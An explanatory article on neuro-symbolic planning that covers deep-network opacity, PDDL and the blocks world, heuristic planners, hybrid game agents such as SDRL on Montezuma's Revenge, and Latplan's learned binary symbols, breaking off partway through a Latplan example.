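# Combining Neural Networks with Symbolic Planning to Make AI Systems Plan and Be Understood

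## Two complaints about deep networks and the hybrid answer

Neuro-symbolic planning divides an AI system's work between two kinds of program. Neural networks, which learn from examples, handle perception and movement. A planner, which works on explicit symbols and rules, chooses the steps and their order. A system that combines the two is called a neuro-symbolic system, or hybrid. Proposals for such systems go back to at least 1990, but interest rose sharply in the second half of the 2010s. By then deep learning dominated the field, and its critics repeatedly complained that networks react when they should plan and that nobody can tell how they reach a decision.

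### What a deep network computes

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, which goes to a layer of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and so on to the output units, which might stand for the ten digits or the positions of a joystick. A deep network has many layers between input and output.

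A training program, not a person, sets the weights. It feeds in an example with a known answer, measures how far off the output is, and calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It then makes those changes and moves on to the next example. The result, as the psychologist Gary Marcus describes it in *Deep Learning* (2018), is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The image classifier that started the boom in 2012 had 650,000 units and 60 million weights, and its makers trained it on roughly a million pictures.

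When the output is an action, the mapping is called a policy, a rule that gives the action to take in each situation or a probability for every possible action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a network that the training program adjusts by trial and error to collect more reward, such as points in a video game. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) compares policies with plans. A plan is a fixed sequence of actions from one starting state to a goal, and it is enough only when every action has a predictable result. A planner finds this sequence before acting, by working through possible sequences with a model of what each action does. A policy is instead learned from past experience, and using it can take as little as one pass through the formula.

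Opacity here means the difficulty of telling from a network's internal numbers why it produced an output, even though every number can be inspected. In ordinary software the programmer names the variables, and Marcus gives `last_character_typed` as a typical name. A reader can trace those names through the code to find out why the program did something. A weight is identified only by its position, such as a certain unit in a certain layer, and a single output may depend on millions of weights at once. Even a network's makers can have this difficulty. *Symbols and Neurons*, a 2026 review of 273 studies by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, describes the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. David Silver of DeepMind, which built the program, admitted to having "no insight" into the choice until much later analysis.

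### The complaints and a reply

Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) made both complaints in the opening paragraph of *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*. They wrote that deep reinforcement learning needs huge training sets and often fails on a task only slightly different from the one it was trained for. It is also "strictly reactive", by which they meant that it doesn't use planning, causal reasoning or analogy. And it is opaque, because people can seldom extract an understandable chain of reasons for an action. They proposed combining a neural back end that turns raw pixels into symbols with a symbolic front end that picks the actions. Their prototype played a very simple game and had no planner, which they proposed only as later work.

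Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to new situations, confusion of correlation with cause, and lack of transparency. In the 1990s he had trained networks to copy a number from input to output, using only even numbers. They failed on every odd number, giving 14 for 15, for example. A later system that played the game Breakout well failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. He wrote that how much transparency matters in the long run "remains unclear", though it matters for debugging and for uses such as medical diagnosis. He wanted to keep deep learning for perception and combine it with symbolic systems, which are good at inference and abstraction.

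The two complaints are separate, though critics tend to treat them as one. A system could plan ahead and still be opaque, and a short list of if-then rules is readable but purely reactive. The first complaint applies to networks that go straight from situation to action, and has never been true of every system that contains a network. AlphaGo, for example, combined its networks with a classical tree search, as van Harmelen and ten Teije (2019) point out in *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*.

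The best-known reply came from Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a program using massive search defeated the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go two decades later, and also in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton said that built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off.

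Sutton's argument counts only partly against symbolic planners. He names two methods that scale with computing power, learning and search, and a planner is a search program. He objects to running that search on a description of the world that people wrote, and he names space and objects among the things researchers should stop building in. His argument is therefore strong against a hybrid whose symbols come from an engineer and much weaker against one that learns its symbols from data.

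All three texts evaluate the systems of their time. Current language models easily handle the commonsense questions that Marcus placed outside the scope of deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Marcus still considers hybrids the most promising path in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026), but the paper's evidence against language models dates from 2022 to 2025, and the models have improved a good deal since. Experiments are needed to determine whether either complaint still holds and whether a planner fixes it.

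### A planning task, worked through

The standard exercise in planning is the blocks world: a table, some blocks, and a gripper that can hold one block at a time. A planning task in this world has five ingredients. There are objects, here the blocks A, B and C. There are predicates, which are named statements about objects that are true or false in a given state:

- `on(x,y)`: block x lies on block y
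- `ontable(x)`: x lies on the table
- `clear(x)`: nothing lies on x
- `holding(x)`: the gripper holds x
- `handempty`: the gripper holds nothing

Operators are symbolic actions, each defined by the predicates that must hold beforehand and the predicates it changes. The blocks world has four: `pick-up` and `put-down` take a block from the table and return it, while `stack` and `unstack` set a block on another and lift it off. The predicates and operators form the domain model, which stays the same from one blocks problem to the next. Each problem also needs a starting state and a goal.

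A classical planner searches such a description for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Most planners read descriptions written in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *PDDL and the Blocks World*, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, credits Drew McDermott of Yale and others with first defining the language. According to the original manual, *PDDL*, it was meant for sharing problems and comparing planners, particularly at a 1998 planning contest. The notation descends from STRIPS, a 1971 planner that, according to Brown University course notes, was used on Shakey, one of the first robots that could reason about its actions.

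Nebel and Mattmüller (2012), in *Principles of AI Planning*, give all four blocks-world operators in PDDL. With the variables renamed, `unstack` looks like this:

```
(:action unstack
  :parameters (?top - block ?below - block)
  :precondition (and (handempty) (clear ?top)
                     (on ?top ?below))
  :effect (and (not (on ?top ?below)) (not (handempty))
               (not (clear ?top)) (clear ?below)
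               (holding ?top)))
```

Words with a question mark are variables, which the planner replaces with actual blocks. The precondition is that the gripper is empty, the top block has nothing on it, and the top block is on the other block. The effect removes the three statements marked `not` and adds two others.

Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, state the same thing as set arithmetic. A state S is the set of statements true at that moment. An action o has three lists: its preconditions pre(o), the statements it adds, add(o), and the statements it deletes, del(o). If pre(o) is contained in S, the next state is

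Result(S, o) = (S ∪ add(o)) ∖ del(o)

and otherwise the action is not available. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the starting state into one containing every goal statement.

UMBC's *Classic Blocks World*, another set of teaching slides, includes a problem in which block C is on B, B is on A, and A is on the table. The goal is to reverse the tower, so that A is on B and B is on C. The shortest plan has six steps.

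| Step | Action | Statements true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| start | | ontable(A), on(B,A), on(C,B), clear(C), handempty |
| 1 | unstack C from B | ontable(A), on(B,A), clear(B), holding(C) |
| 2 | put down C | ontable(A), on(B,A), clear(B), ontable(C), clear(C), handempty |
| 3 | unstack B from A | ontable(A), clear(A), ontable(C), clear(C), holding(B) |
| 4 | stack B on C | ontable(A), clear(A), ontable(C), on(B,C), clear(B), handempty |
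| 5 | pick up A | ontable(C), on(B,C), clear(B), holding(A) |
| 6 | stack A on B | ontable(C), on(B,C), on(A,B), clear(A), handempty |

No plan can be shorter, because all three blocks must move and each move takes two actions, one to lift the block and one to set it down. The first three of the six actions make neither goal statement true, so a program that judged each action only by whether it achieved part of the goal would have no reason to take them.

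### Why planning is hard, and how planners cope

Three blocks and a gripper allow 22 different states, so a program can go through them all. Four blocks allow 125. Nebel and Mattmüller show a run of Pyperplan, a small planner, on a four-block task. It expanded 114 search nodes and found a six-step plan in about four milliseconds. If it visited no state twice, it went through nearly every possible state. With ten blocks there are more than a hundred million states, and searching this way soon becomes hopeless.

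In general, planning is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Every known method can, on some tasks, need time that grows exponentially with the size of the task. The blocks world is easier, because a program can always put every block on the table and build the goal towers from there. But Gupta and Nau (1991) proved in *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* that finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no fast general method is known. Special-purpose programs can find nearly shortest plans quickly. Those of Slaney and Thiebaux, in *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, handled ten thousand blocks in a second. These programs work only for blocks, whereas a classical planner accepts any domain model.

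The planner's main tool is a heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain from a given state to the goal. A good estimate lets the planner explore promising states first and skip most of the others. The most influential way to get one is to solve an easier version of the task in which actions delete nothing, so any statement that becomes true stays true.

In the block problem, the easier version needs five actions from the starting state: unstack C, unstack B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. It doesn't need `put-down C` because `handempty` was true at the start and nothing deletes it, even while the gripper holds C. The estimate is therefore five, while the true distance is six. Repeating the calculation after each step of the real plan gives 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, which are all correct. In this small case, a planner that always moved to the neighbouring state with the lowest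 estimate would go directly to the goal.

Hoffmann and Nebel built their planner FF on this idea. They proved that a solution to the easier version can be found in polynomial time, so the time grows modestly with the size of the task. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2005) notes that finding the shortest solution is NP-hard even without deletions, so the solution FF finds may not be the shortest. FF counts the actions in that solution, searches outward until it reaches a state with a lower count, commits to that state and repeats. If this leads to a dead end, FF starts again with a slower, more thorough search.

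At the 2000 planning competition, FF outperformed every other fully automatic system. Its developers say it did so because the benchmark tasks have a simple structure that the method exploits, and because they had developed it on many of those same tasks. Heuristic search has therefore been shown to work on the kinds of tasks people tend to write down, but a domain model that a network has learned from images may not have the same simple structure.

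### Joining the two halves

Everything so far assumes that somebody has already entered `on(C,B)` into the starting state, but a robot has only a camera image. Turning that image into symbols is a practical form of the problem Harnad (1990) named in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. A symbol system manipulates tokens purely by their shape, and the people who read the tokens supply their meaning. Harnad compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes Harnad's question, how symbols inside a system could have a meaning of their own, from the question of whether the system understands anything.

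For Garnelo and colleagues the difficulty is a major reason why classical symbolic AI disappointed. Predicates written by hand cannot capture the variety of real perceptual data, and they do not adapt to an unfamiliar environment. In robotics the word grounding has taken on a modest working sense: deciding from images or sensor readings which predicates are true. (Planning textbooks also use it for replacing variables with objects, which is a different matter.)

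Harnad's solution was a hybrid. Networks would learn which features of the sensory input pick out a category, such as horses, and the category's name would then serve as an elementary symbol. He added that such a system would have no separate symbolic module, but later engineers have mostly ignored this condition, and the common design today includes one. Van Harmelen and ten Teije describe that design as a chain in which a learner turns data into symbols and a reasoner turns those symbols into further symbols. They see the two halves as complementary because symbolic systems cope badly with noise, require a lot of expert labour and run into combinatorial explosions, but are strong where learned systems are weak.

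In the block problem, a network would take the camera image and output true or false for each of the sixteen statements that three blocks and a gripper allow. The planner would take those values as its starting state and return the six steps. Each step has a skill, a learned controller that carries out one operator in the physical or simulated world. The skill for `unstack`, for example, turns joint angles and camera readings into arm movements. After each skill runs, the network can read the scene again, and if the scene differs from the operator's expected result, the planner can plan again from the actual state. Núñez-Molina and colleagues describe a system of this type, in which a symbolic planner plans the subtasks and reinforcement learning produces a policy for each. The usual alternative is an end-to-end model, a single network that goes from input to action with no separate planner.

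The weak point of a hybrid system is the handoff from network to planner. Suppose the network wrongly outputs `clear(B)` because it misses that C is still on top. The planner will then produce a plan that is valid for the wrong scene, beginning with the gripper closing on a block that has another on it. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026) attributes this problem to the conversion of graded network outputs into true-or-false facts. After that conversion, the planner cannot correct a perceptual error or account for how uncertain the network's output was. A failed plan also cannot help train the network, because the error signal does not pass back through the symbols. The framework keeps truth values graded throughout, so that training can adjust perception and planning together.

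### Four things a person might want to read

Supporters of hybrids often call them interpretable, but they use the word to mean several different things. The claim also usually rests on the designers' own judgement. Stan and colleagues found that studies evaluate symbolic explanation very unevenly and rarely test it with human subjects.

The plan is the easiest thing to read. An observer can see from its six lines what the robot is about to do, and in what order, early enough to stop it. The plan does not show why C has to go on the table first.

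That requires the domain model. Anyone who reads the preconditions of `unstack` can work out that B is blocked until C is removed, and that the gripper must be empty to remove C. A person can also check the model for mistakes, or change a rule and predict what will follow. This is feasible with four operators over five predicates, but few people would get through a model with hundreds of machine-made operators, even though it is also explicit.

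A predicate's name may also not match what the predicate represents. The planner processes only the form of its symbols, so it would return the same plan, with only the names changed, if `clear` were called `p17`. The English word is a label for human readers. In a running robot, what the symbol stands for depends on the network that determines when it is true, and that network may have learned to respond to a shadow or the colour of the top block. Belle and Marcus concede that networks in hybrid systems can learn properties other than the intended ones. A person can therefore find the plan and the domain model easy to read and still be wrong about what they refer to.

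Finally, if the controller for a skill such as `unstack` is a neural network, the way it moves the arm is as opaque as anything the critics complained about in 2016. The hybrid does make the opaque part smaller, and it specifies when the skill should start and what result it should produce, so an observer can at least tell when the skill has failed.

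## Game-playing agents with a symbolic layer

Garnelo and colleagues' 2016 prototype plays a game on a small board of circles and crosses. It moves a plus sign up, down, left or right. Touching a cross gains a point, touching a circle loses one, and the touched object disappears. In some versions the objects are always arranged in the same grid, and in others their positions change at random with every game.

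The program first has to find the objects. It uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it from the compressed version, so nobody has to label anything. The designers trained it on 5,000 random images. The program then treats the pixels with the strongest activations in the network's middle layer as objects, and it counts objects with similar activation patterns as one type. A tracker matches objects from one frame to the next, scoring each possible match by

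L = w₁ · 1/(1 + d) + w₂ · T + w₃ · 1/(1 + ΔN)

Here d is the distance between the two positions, T is the learned probability that an object of the first type turns into one of the second, and ΔN is the difference in how many neighbours they have. The designers chose the weights w by hand.

The last stage is Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. A Q value estimates how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each move the program corrects its estimate:

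Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The term in brackets is the reward r plus the best value available from the next state s′, multiplied by the discount factor γ, minus the old estimate. The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The prototype keeps a separate table of Q values for each pair of object types, and the state in each table is only the position of one object relative to the other. To choose a move, the program adds the entries from every table that applies. If a cross lies one step up and a circle one step to the right, the plus–cross table gives "up" a value near +1 and the plus–circle table gives "right" a value near −1, so the program moves up.

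Garnelo's team compared the prototype with DQN, DeepMind's deep Q-network, which replaces the table with one deep network that reads pixels. With objects placed at random, about 70% of the objects the prototype collected were crosses. DQN stayed near 50% after 1,000 rounds of training, the same as collecting objects at random. On the fixed grid, DQN reached 100% and the prototype only 70%. DQN had learned a diagonal route that touched only crosses, which is useless once the objects move. When the researchers trained both systems on the grid and tested them on random boards, the prototype again got about 70% and DQN did no better than chance. The prototype's tables cover only nearby objects, so what it learns applies to any layout, but it can get stuck among circles when the crosses are too far away for the tables to cover.

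The prototype has no planner and only looks up values for its present surroundings, so it is as reactive as DQN. Its only improvement over DQN is that it is less opaque, since a person can trace a move back to a few table entries about named pairs of objects. Garnelo and colleagues left the planner for later. They expected it to help in games where rewards are rare, because a program could then search for a sequence of actions that leads to a reward instead of having to find one by chance.

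### Planning with learned rewards

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game of this kind. In its first room an explorer has to climb down some ladders, get past a rolling skull, pick up a key, climb back and open a door. The key is worth 100 points and the door 300, and nothing else in the room scores. Earning both rewards takes more than 200 joystick actions, so an agent that starts by acting at random almost never sees a reward, and DQN scored 0.

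In *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) got an agent through the room by dividing the work between two networks. The upper network picks an object to reach, such as a ladder or the key. The lower network controls the joystick and receives its own reward whenever it reaches the chosen object. Their system, h-DQN, earned around 400 points per game after about 2.3 million steps of training for the lower network and another 2 million for both together. The upper network learns which object to pick by trial and error, without a planner.

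*PEORL* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2018) puts a symbolic planner in that upper position, though it uses tables instead of deep networks and was tested only on small grid worlds. Learning helped where the planner's rules were incomplete. In one grid, a taxi fetches a passenger, and the rules left out a bonus for driving through a certain square. A planner working alone always took the shortest route and never found the bonus. PEORL fed the rewards it had received back into the planning problem, tried longer routes and found it. In another grid, the rules left out bumpers that each took away up to 30 points, and the planner alone did worst of all. But in the plain taxi game, where the shortest route is best, the planner alone had the best score throughout.

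### How SDRL works

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *SDRL*, extended PEORL to deep networks and raw images. SDRL (Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning) has three components, and they work in a loop:

1. A planner searches human-written rules for a sequence of subtasks. The planner is CLINGO, a general logic solver, and the rules are in a language called BC, though the designers note that PDDL would serve as well. Each subtask is a change from one symbolic state to another, such as from "at the middle platform" to "at the lower right ladder".
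2. A controller learns each subtask by deep Q-learning from screen images. It gets +1 for reaching the subtask's end state and −1 for losing a life. A detector reads the screen and reports when that state is true.
3. A meta-controller grades each subtask by its success rate ε over the last 100 episodes, and sends the results back to the planner.

The grade for subtask g in state s is

r_e(s,g) = −ψ if ε < 0.9, and r(s,g) if ε ≥ 0.9

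where ψ is a large penalty, 100 in the game experiment, and r(s,g) is the reward that the game itself pays during the subtask. A subtask that fails more than one time in ten therefore counts as a heavy loss, however valuable its goal may be. From these grades the meta-controller keeps a running estimate ρ(s,a) of what each subtask is worth, and the quality of a plan Π is the sum along its steps:

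quality(Π) = Σ ρ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The planner searches for a plan with higher quality than the last one. Untried subtasks start with a very large ρ, which favors plans that include them. The loop ends when no better plan exists.

Adding up these estimates ranks plans correctly once the estimates have settled. At that point, ρ(s,a) = r_e(s,a) − V(s) + V(s′), where V(s) is the best long-run value available from s. In the sum over a plan, each intermediate V is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. This leaves the total of the grades, minus V at the start, which is the same for every plan, plus V at the end, which is zero because nothing is left to do. The plan with the highest quality therefore also has the highest total grade. Lyu and colleagues use this to prove that the loop stops at the best plan, provided that the meta-controller's estimates converge. They do not prove that the estimates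 converge, and "best" means best among the plans that the human-written rules allow.

Dropping PEORL's fixed goal also made SDRL more flexible. In another taxi experiment, the reward for delivering the passenger fell by 5 points in each of ten successive tasks, while a coupon on the map kept its value of 10. From the eighth task on, collecting the coupon and ignoring the passenger gave a higher reward. SDRL switched to the coupon, while PEORL kept delivering the passenger because that was still its goal. SDRL had learned more slowly at first because it had to discover that delivering the passenger was rewarded.

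### One planning round in the first room

Suppose that, early in training, the explorer stands on the middle platform without the key. The planner uses the rules to produce a plan with three subtasks: go to the lower right ladder, then the lower left ladder, then the key. The controller runs its policy for the first subtask until the detector finds the explorer at the ladder or the step limit runs out, and then moves on to the next subtask.

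Suppose the first two subtasks now succeed 95% of the time and the third only 40%. The third gets a grade of −100. The first two get −10 each, a small penalty that the designers set for learned subtasks in this game to favor shorter plans. The paper does not explain how this penalty combines with the game's own 100 and 300 points. As these grades enter the estimates, the plan's quality falls from its optimistic starting value. The planner then looks for a better plan, and one with an untried subtask, such as running to the left of the skull, now scores higher. If further practice lifts the third subtask's success rate above 0.9, it no longer gets −100, and plans that include the key score well again.

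The final plan had seven subtasks:

| Step | Subtask | Points from the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | middle platform to lower right ladder | 0 |
| 2 | lower right ladder to lower left ladder | 0 |
| 3 | lower left ladder to key | 100 |
| 4 | key to lower left ladder | 0 |
| 5 | lower left ladder to lower right ladder | 0 |
| 6 | lower right ladder to middle platform | 0 |
| 7 | middle platform to right door, with the key | 300 |

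Over ten runs, SDRL found the plan for collecting the key after about 0.5 million samples and reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million. h-DQN still could not score 400 reliably at 2.5 million. The rules defined 13 subtasks, of which the controller learned ten and the final plan used seven. Of the three learned subtasks that the plan did not use, one, running from the lower right ladder to the left of the skull, reached the 0.9 threshold and then fell back to zero. The other two worked but did not help, such as walking to the locked door without the key. The planner dropped the three subtasks that the controller never learned, which were all long trips, such as going directly from the lower right ladder to the key.

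### How much the planner helped

SDRL's advantage over h-DQN was smaller when other researchers repeated the comparison. In *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021) gave both systems the same low-level controller and changed only the part that chooses subtasks. Both reached 400 points, SDRL after nearly 1.5 million steps and h-DQN after 1.8 million. Ma's team attributed this saving of about a sixth to the random exploration h-DQN needs to find a good order of subtasks. This is the better test of the planner because it holds more of the system constant. Much of the gap in the original experiment probably came from how Lyu's team defined their subtasks, which they say were easier to learn than h-DQN's.

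The small saving is also unsurprising, because the room requires very little planning. Six locations, each with or without the key, make twelve combinations, fewer than the 22 states of a blocks world with three blocks. A network can learn the right order of seven subtasks by trial and error in a reasonable time.

A planner helps much more when the right order of steps is harder to find by accident. *SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a simplified version of Minecraft, where an agent collects coins in nine rooms and may have to make planks, sticks and a pickaxe to clear a blocked door. The paper's system, also called SAGE, collected about 65 of the 75 coins. h-DQN, which had the same pre-trained skills but no planner, often got stuck in the first room. Chester's team suspect that it wasted materials, since one wrong step in making a pickaxe can use them up for good.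 The test had only three runs per system, but the contrast is large and the planner is the main difference between the two systems.

### What people had to write

SDRL's designers supplied all of its symbols. They chose the six locations and wrote the causal rules for which moves are possible and what each one changes. They also programmed a detector that finds the explorer, the skull, the ladders and the platforms in the pixels and determines which symbolic statements are true. For example, it can check whether the explorer has the key by testing whether their bounding boxes overlap.

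Lyu and colleagues argue that this work is modest. The rules can be coarse, because learning makes up for what they leave out, and rules for one game carry over to another. For example, driving a taxi to a passenger and walking an explorer to a key both involve moving between places and picking something up. The detector adds no work compared with h-DQN, since Kulkarni and colleagues also built a custom object detector for the game.

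Ma and colleagues disagree with the SDRL team about how hard the rules are to write. They say SDRL needs six locations, five predicates and a full model of what each move does, and they consider the model by far the hardest part to write for a complicated environment. Neither team reports how many hours the work took, so the dispute rests on judgement. Ma's own system keeps hand-written locations and predicates but learns its rules for choosing subtasks, such as one that amounts to "if the man does not have the key, go to the key". The system needed 1.8 million steps, the same as h-DQN, so without the hand-written model it also lost the planner's reduction in steps. The learned rules are not always true, and Ma's team had to pick out the sensible ones by hand.

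SDRL's design has limits that better rules would not remove. It assumes that every episode starts in the same symbolic state and ends after one plan, and its meta-controller keeps a table with an entry for each state. Chester and colleagues could run it on a small taxi map with 525 symbolic states but not on their larger tasks, which have more than a trillion. Even on the small map, it could not reliably beat a planner with a fixed script. New passengers always appeared in the same corner, but only after the last delivery, and SDRL could not plan for a passenger who had not yet appeared. Chester and colleagues call its planning "inherently reactive", and critics also describe deep networks as reactive.

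### Which parts a person can read

Lyu and colleagues call their system "interpretable by construction". They say interpretability is qualitative and support their claim with figures, mainly the plan drawn on a picture of the room and curves of each subtask's success rate during training. They did not test whether these figures help people predict the agent's behaviour or find faults in it.

Much of SDRL is nevertheless readable. The plan is seven short lines, and the rules show why the explorer has to fetch the key before going to the door. The symbols have definite meanings because ordinary code decides when each one is true, and a programmer can inspect the test for "has the key". A hybrid that uses a learned network for this step loses that advantage. A programmer can also inspect the planner's preferences, which are a short list of numbers attached to named subtasks.

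But each subtask is still a deep network that turns pixels into joystick movements, and nobody can read from it how the explorer times a jump over the skull. When one subtask reached 90% success and then collapsed, the success curve showed which subtask had failed and when, which is more than a single network for the whole room would offer. The paper attributes the collapse only to "the instability of DQN". The choice and order of subtasks are therefore interpretable, but the 200 or so joystick actions that carry them out are as opaque as in DQN.

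### What neural agents did next

SDRL was soon obsolete as a way of scoring points. In October 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI reported an agent that averaged about 8,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with no rules, planner or object detector. It received a bonus for reaching screens it had rarely seen. Rarity was measured by how badly one network predicted the output of another, fixed network. In January 2019, Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues reported that their system, Go-Explore, averaged more than 43,000. It kept an archive of places it had reached, returned to one of them by reloading a saved game, explored from there, and finally trained a network to reproduce its best runs. Both agents played far beyond the first room, the only one in which SDRL was tested.

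These results fit Sutton's argument that general methods overtake built-in knowledge as computing power grows. But Burda's agent trained on roughly two billion frames, hundreds of times more experience than SDRL used for its one room, and Go-Explore relied on being able to reload the game at will, which a robot in a real kitchen cannot do. Neither agent offers a readable plan. The case for a symbolic layer was therefore weaker after 2018 on performance, but not on the amount of experience needed or on how well people can understand the agent.

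### Language models as rule writers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly tried to reduce the hand labour. Ye, Arenz and Kersting (2025), in *Learning from Less*, had the language model GPT-4o draft the rules for a grid game with keys and doors, and people then checked and corrected them. Their planner, Dylan, can either control the agent or give an ordinary reinforcement learner a small extra reward for each step of the plan it completes in the right order. On a 16-by-16 grid, PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed to learn the task alone but succeeded with these rewards.

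Dylan can also string together skills the agent already has. It reached the goal while avoiding a trap 98% of the time, compared with 42% for PPO. PPO had trained only to reach the goal, with no information about the trap, which makes the gap less impressive. The environment also gives Dylan its symbolic states directly, so the experiments don't address the problem of extracting them from images.

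An agent can also learn operators from experience. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2022 method in which the agent acts at random until some symbolic statement changes. The program records the states before and after the change as a new operator, which Metric-FF, a planner descended from FF, can then use in plans. A language model names each learned skill so that the agent can look it up in a later task. For example, when an office robot goes from having coffee to having delivered it, the model names the skill `act(coffee, office)`. The method doesn't need the hand-written causal rules that SDRL did, but people still choose the statements that make up a state, and the system still needs a function that reads them from the screen. Yao's team tested it on an office grid world and on Montezuma's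 Revenge, and report that it learned from less data and transferred better between tasks than the methods they compared it with.

A related approach gets its rules from easier versions of the same task. *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) describes an agent that learns on small grids with few objects, turns what it learned into approximate logical rules, and uses them to suggest promising actions on larger grids where rewards are rarer.

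Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, keep the readable upper layer and leave out the planner. In their system, NEXUS, a list of if-then rules picks which neural skill to use at each moment. In the submarine game Seaquest, one rule sends the submarine to the surface when oxygen is low. A language model can use the game's manual to write both the rules and the reward that trains each skill. In the strictest version, no two rules can apply at once, so a person can always trace the choice of skill to a single rule. A looser version lets several rules apply and leaves the final choice to a network, which makes the rules shorter but the decision harder to read. Emunds's team report that NEXUS is competitive with purely neural agents and handles simplified games better, such as those with the enemies removed. Removing the enemies makes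 a game easier but sharply lowers the scores of many deep agents.

NEXUS addresses the complaint about opacity but hardly addresses the one about planning, because its rules react to the current state and never search ahead. It also relies on the environment to supply the objects and their positions, whereas the 2016 prototype found its circles and crosses in the pixels.

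## Latplan: learning a planner's symbols from images

For almost all of the planning agents in games, people chose the statements that could be true of a scene. In *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*, Asai and Fukunaga (2017) tried to avoid choosing these statements by hand. Their system, Latplan, learns from pairs of unlabeled images that show a puzzle before and after one legal move. It isn't told that the puzzle has tiles, that tiles slide, or which move connects the two images. A user then supplies images of a starting position and the goal, and Latplan returns a series of images that leads from one to the other.

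The two researchers had in mind situations where nobody is available to write a domain model, such as a spacecraft exploring on its own. Learning the symbols also avoids much of Sutton's objection to hybrids. Latplan still assumes that every action has a predictable result, as classical planning requires, and that each image shows the whole state.

Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the system so that it learns a complete PDDL model from a sample of moves. They describe the new version in a much longer paper with the same main title, *Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space*.

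### Turning a picture into bits

Latplan starts with an autoencoder, the same kind of compress-and-rebuild network that found the circles and crosses in Garnelo's prototype. Each unit in the middle layer must end up as 0 or 1, so the planner can treat each unit as a statement that is false or true, and the whole string of bits as a state. The 2017 version used 36 bits, and the 2021 version used 50, 100 or 300.

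Simply rounding the middle layer would make the network impossible to train in the usual way. A tiny change to a weight normally leaves a rounded output where it was, so the training program can't tell which changes would reduce the error. Latplan instead uses a technique called Binary-Concrete, which calculates each bit as

z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ)

Here l is the raw number the encoder produces for the bit, and the sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The noise is log u − log(1 − u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The temperature τ starts at 5 and falls to 0.5 during training. If l is 2 and the noise is zero, z is 0.60 at the starting temperature and 0.98 at the final one. The output therefore changes smoothly enough to train on at first, and the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds the image, gradually adapts to values near 0 and 1. After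 training, the program drops the noise and sets the bit to 0 if l is negative and to 1 otherwise.

### Why some bits flipped, and the sparse prior

The 8-puzzle has 362,880 arrangements of its tiles, so 19 bits would be enough to tell them apart. A network with 300 bits has many it doesn't need, and these tend to flip at random, even between two nearly identical images. This doesn't hurt the rebuilt picture, because the decoder learns to ignore them. But a planner treats two strings that differ in one meaningless bit as different states. It may search the same position several times, or find no route at all if the known moves reach one version of a position but continue to the goal only from another.

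The usual training method encourages this. It includes a prior, a default probability of being true that training pulls every bit towards, and the standard prior is 0.5, a coin flip. Asai and colleagues changed it to ε = 0.1. For a bit that is true with probability q, the penalty for departing from the prior is

−H(q) + αq − log(1 − ε), where α = log((1 − ε)/ε)

H(q) is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is highest at q = 0.5. With the standard prior, α is zero, so the penalty is lowest when the bit is completely random. With ε = 0.1, α is about 2.2, so training favors a false bit unless a true one helps to rebuild the image.

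Spare bits are stable under the new sparse prior because they settle near l = −2.2, safely on the false side of the cutoff. Under the standard prior, they settle at l = 0, exactly on the cutoff, where the slightest noise in the image can flip them.

In tests with noisy images, the bits did flip less often, and there were fewer problems on which the planner ran out of states to search without finding a plan. The number of problems solved rose modestly. Under the best planner setting, the final system found valid plans for 256 of 280 problems with the sparse prior and 248 with the standard one. When the researchers added noise to the start and goal images, those counts fell to 238 and 236.

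### One move, stage by stage

A second network assigns each pair of before and after strings to one of at most 6,000 numbered actions. It trains together with the autoencoder, so the bits take on a form that suits simple actions. Suppose tile 4 slides up into the blank square and the code has only four bits, z0 to z3.

1. The encoder turns the "before" image into 1010 and the "after" image into 1100.
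2. The action network assigns the pair to action 7. Other pairs in which tile 4 makes the same slide should get the same number, wherever the remaining tiles are.
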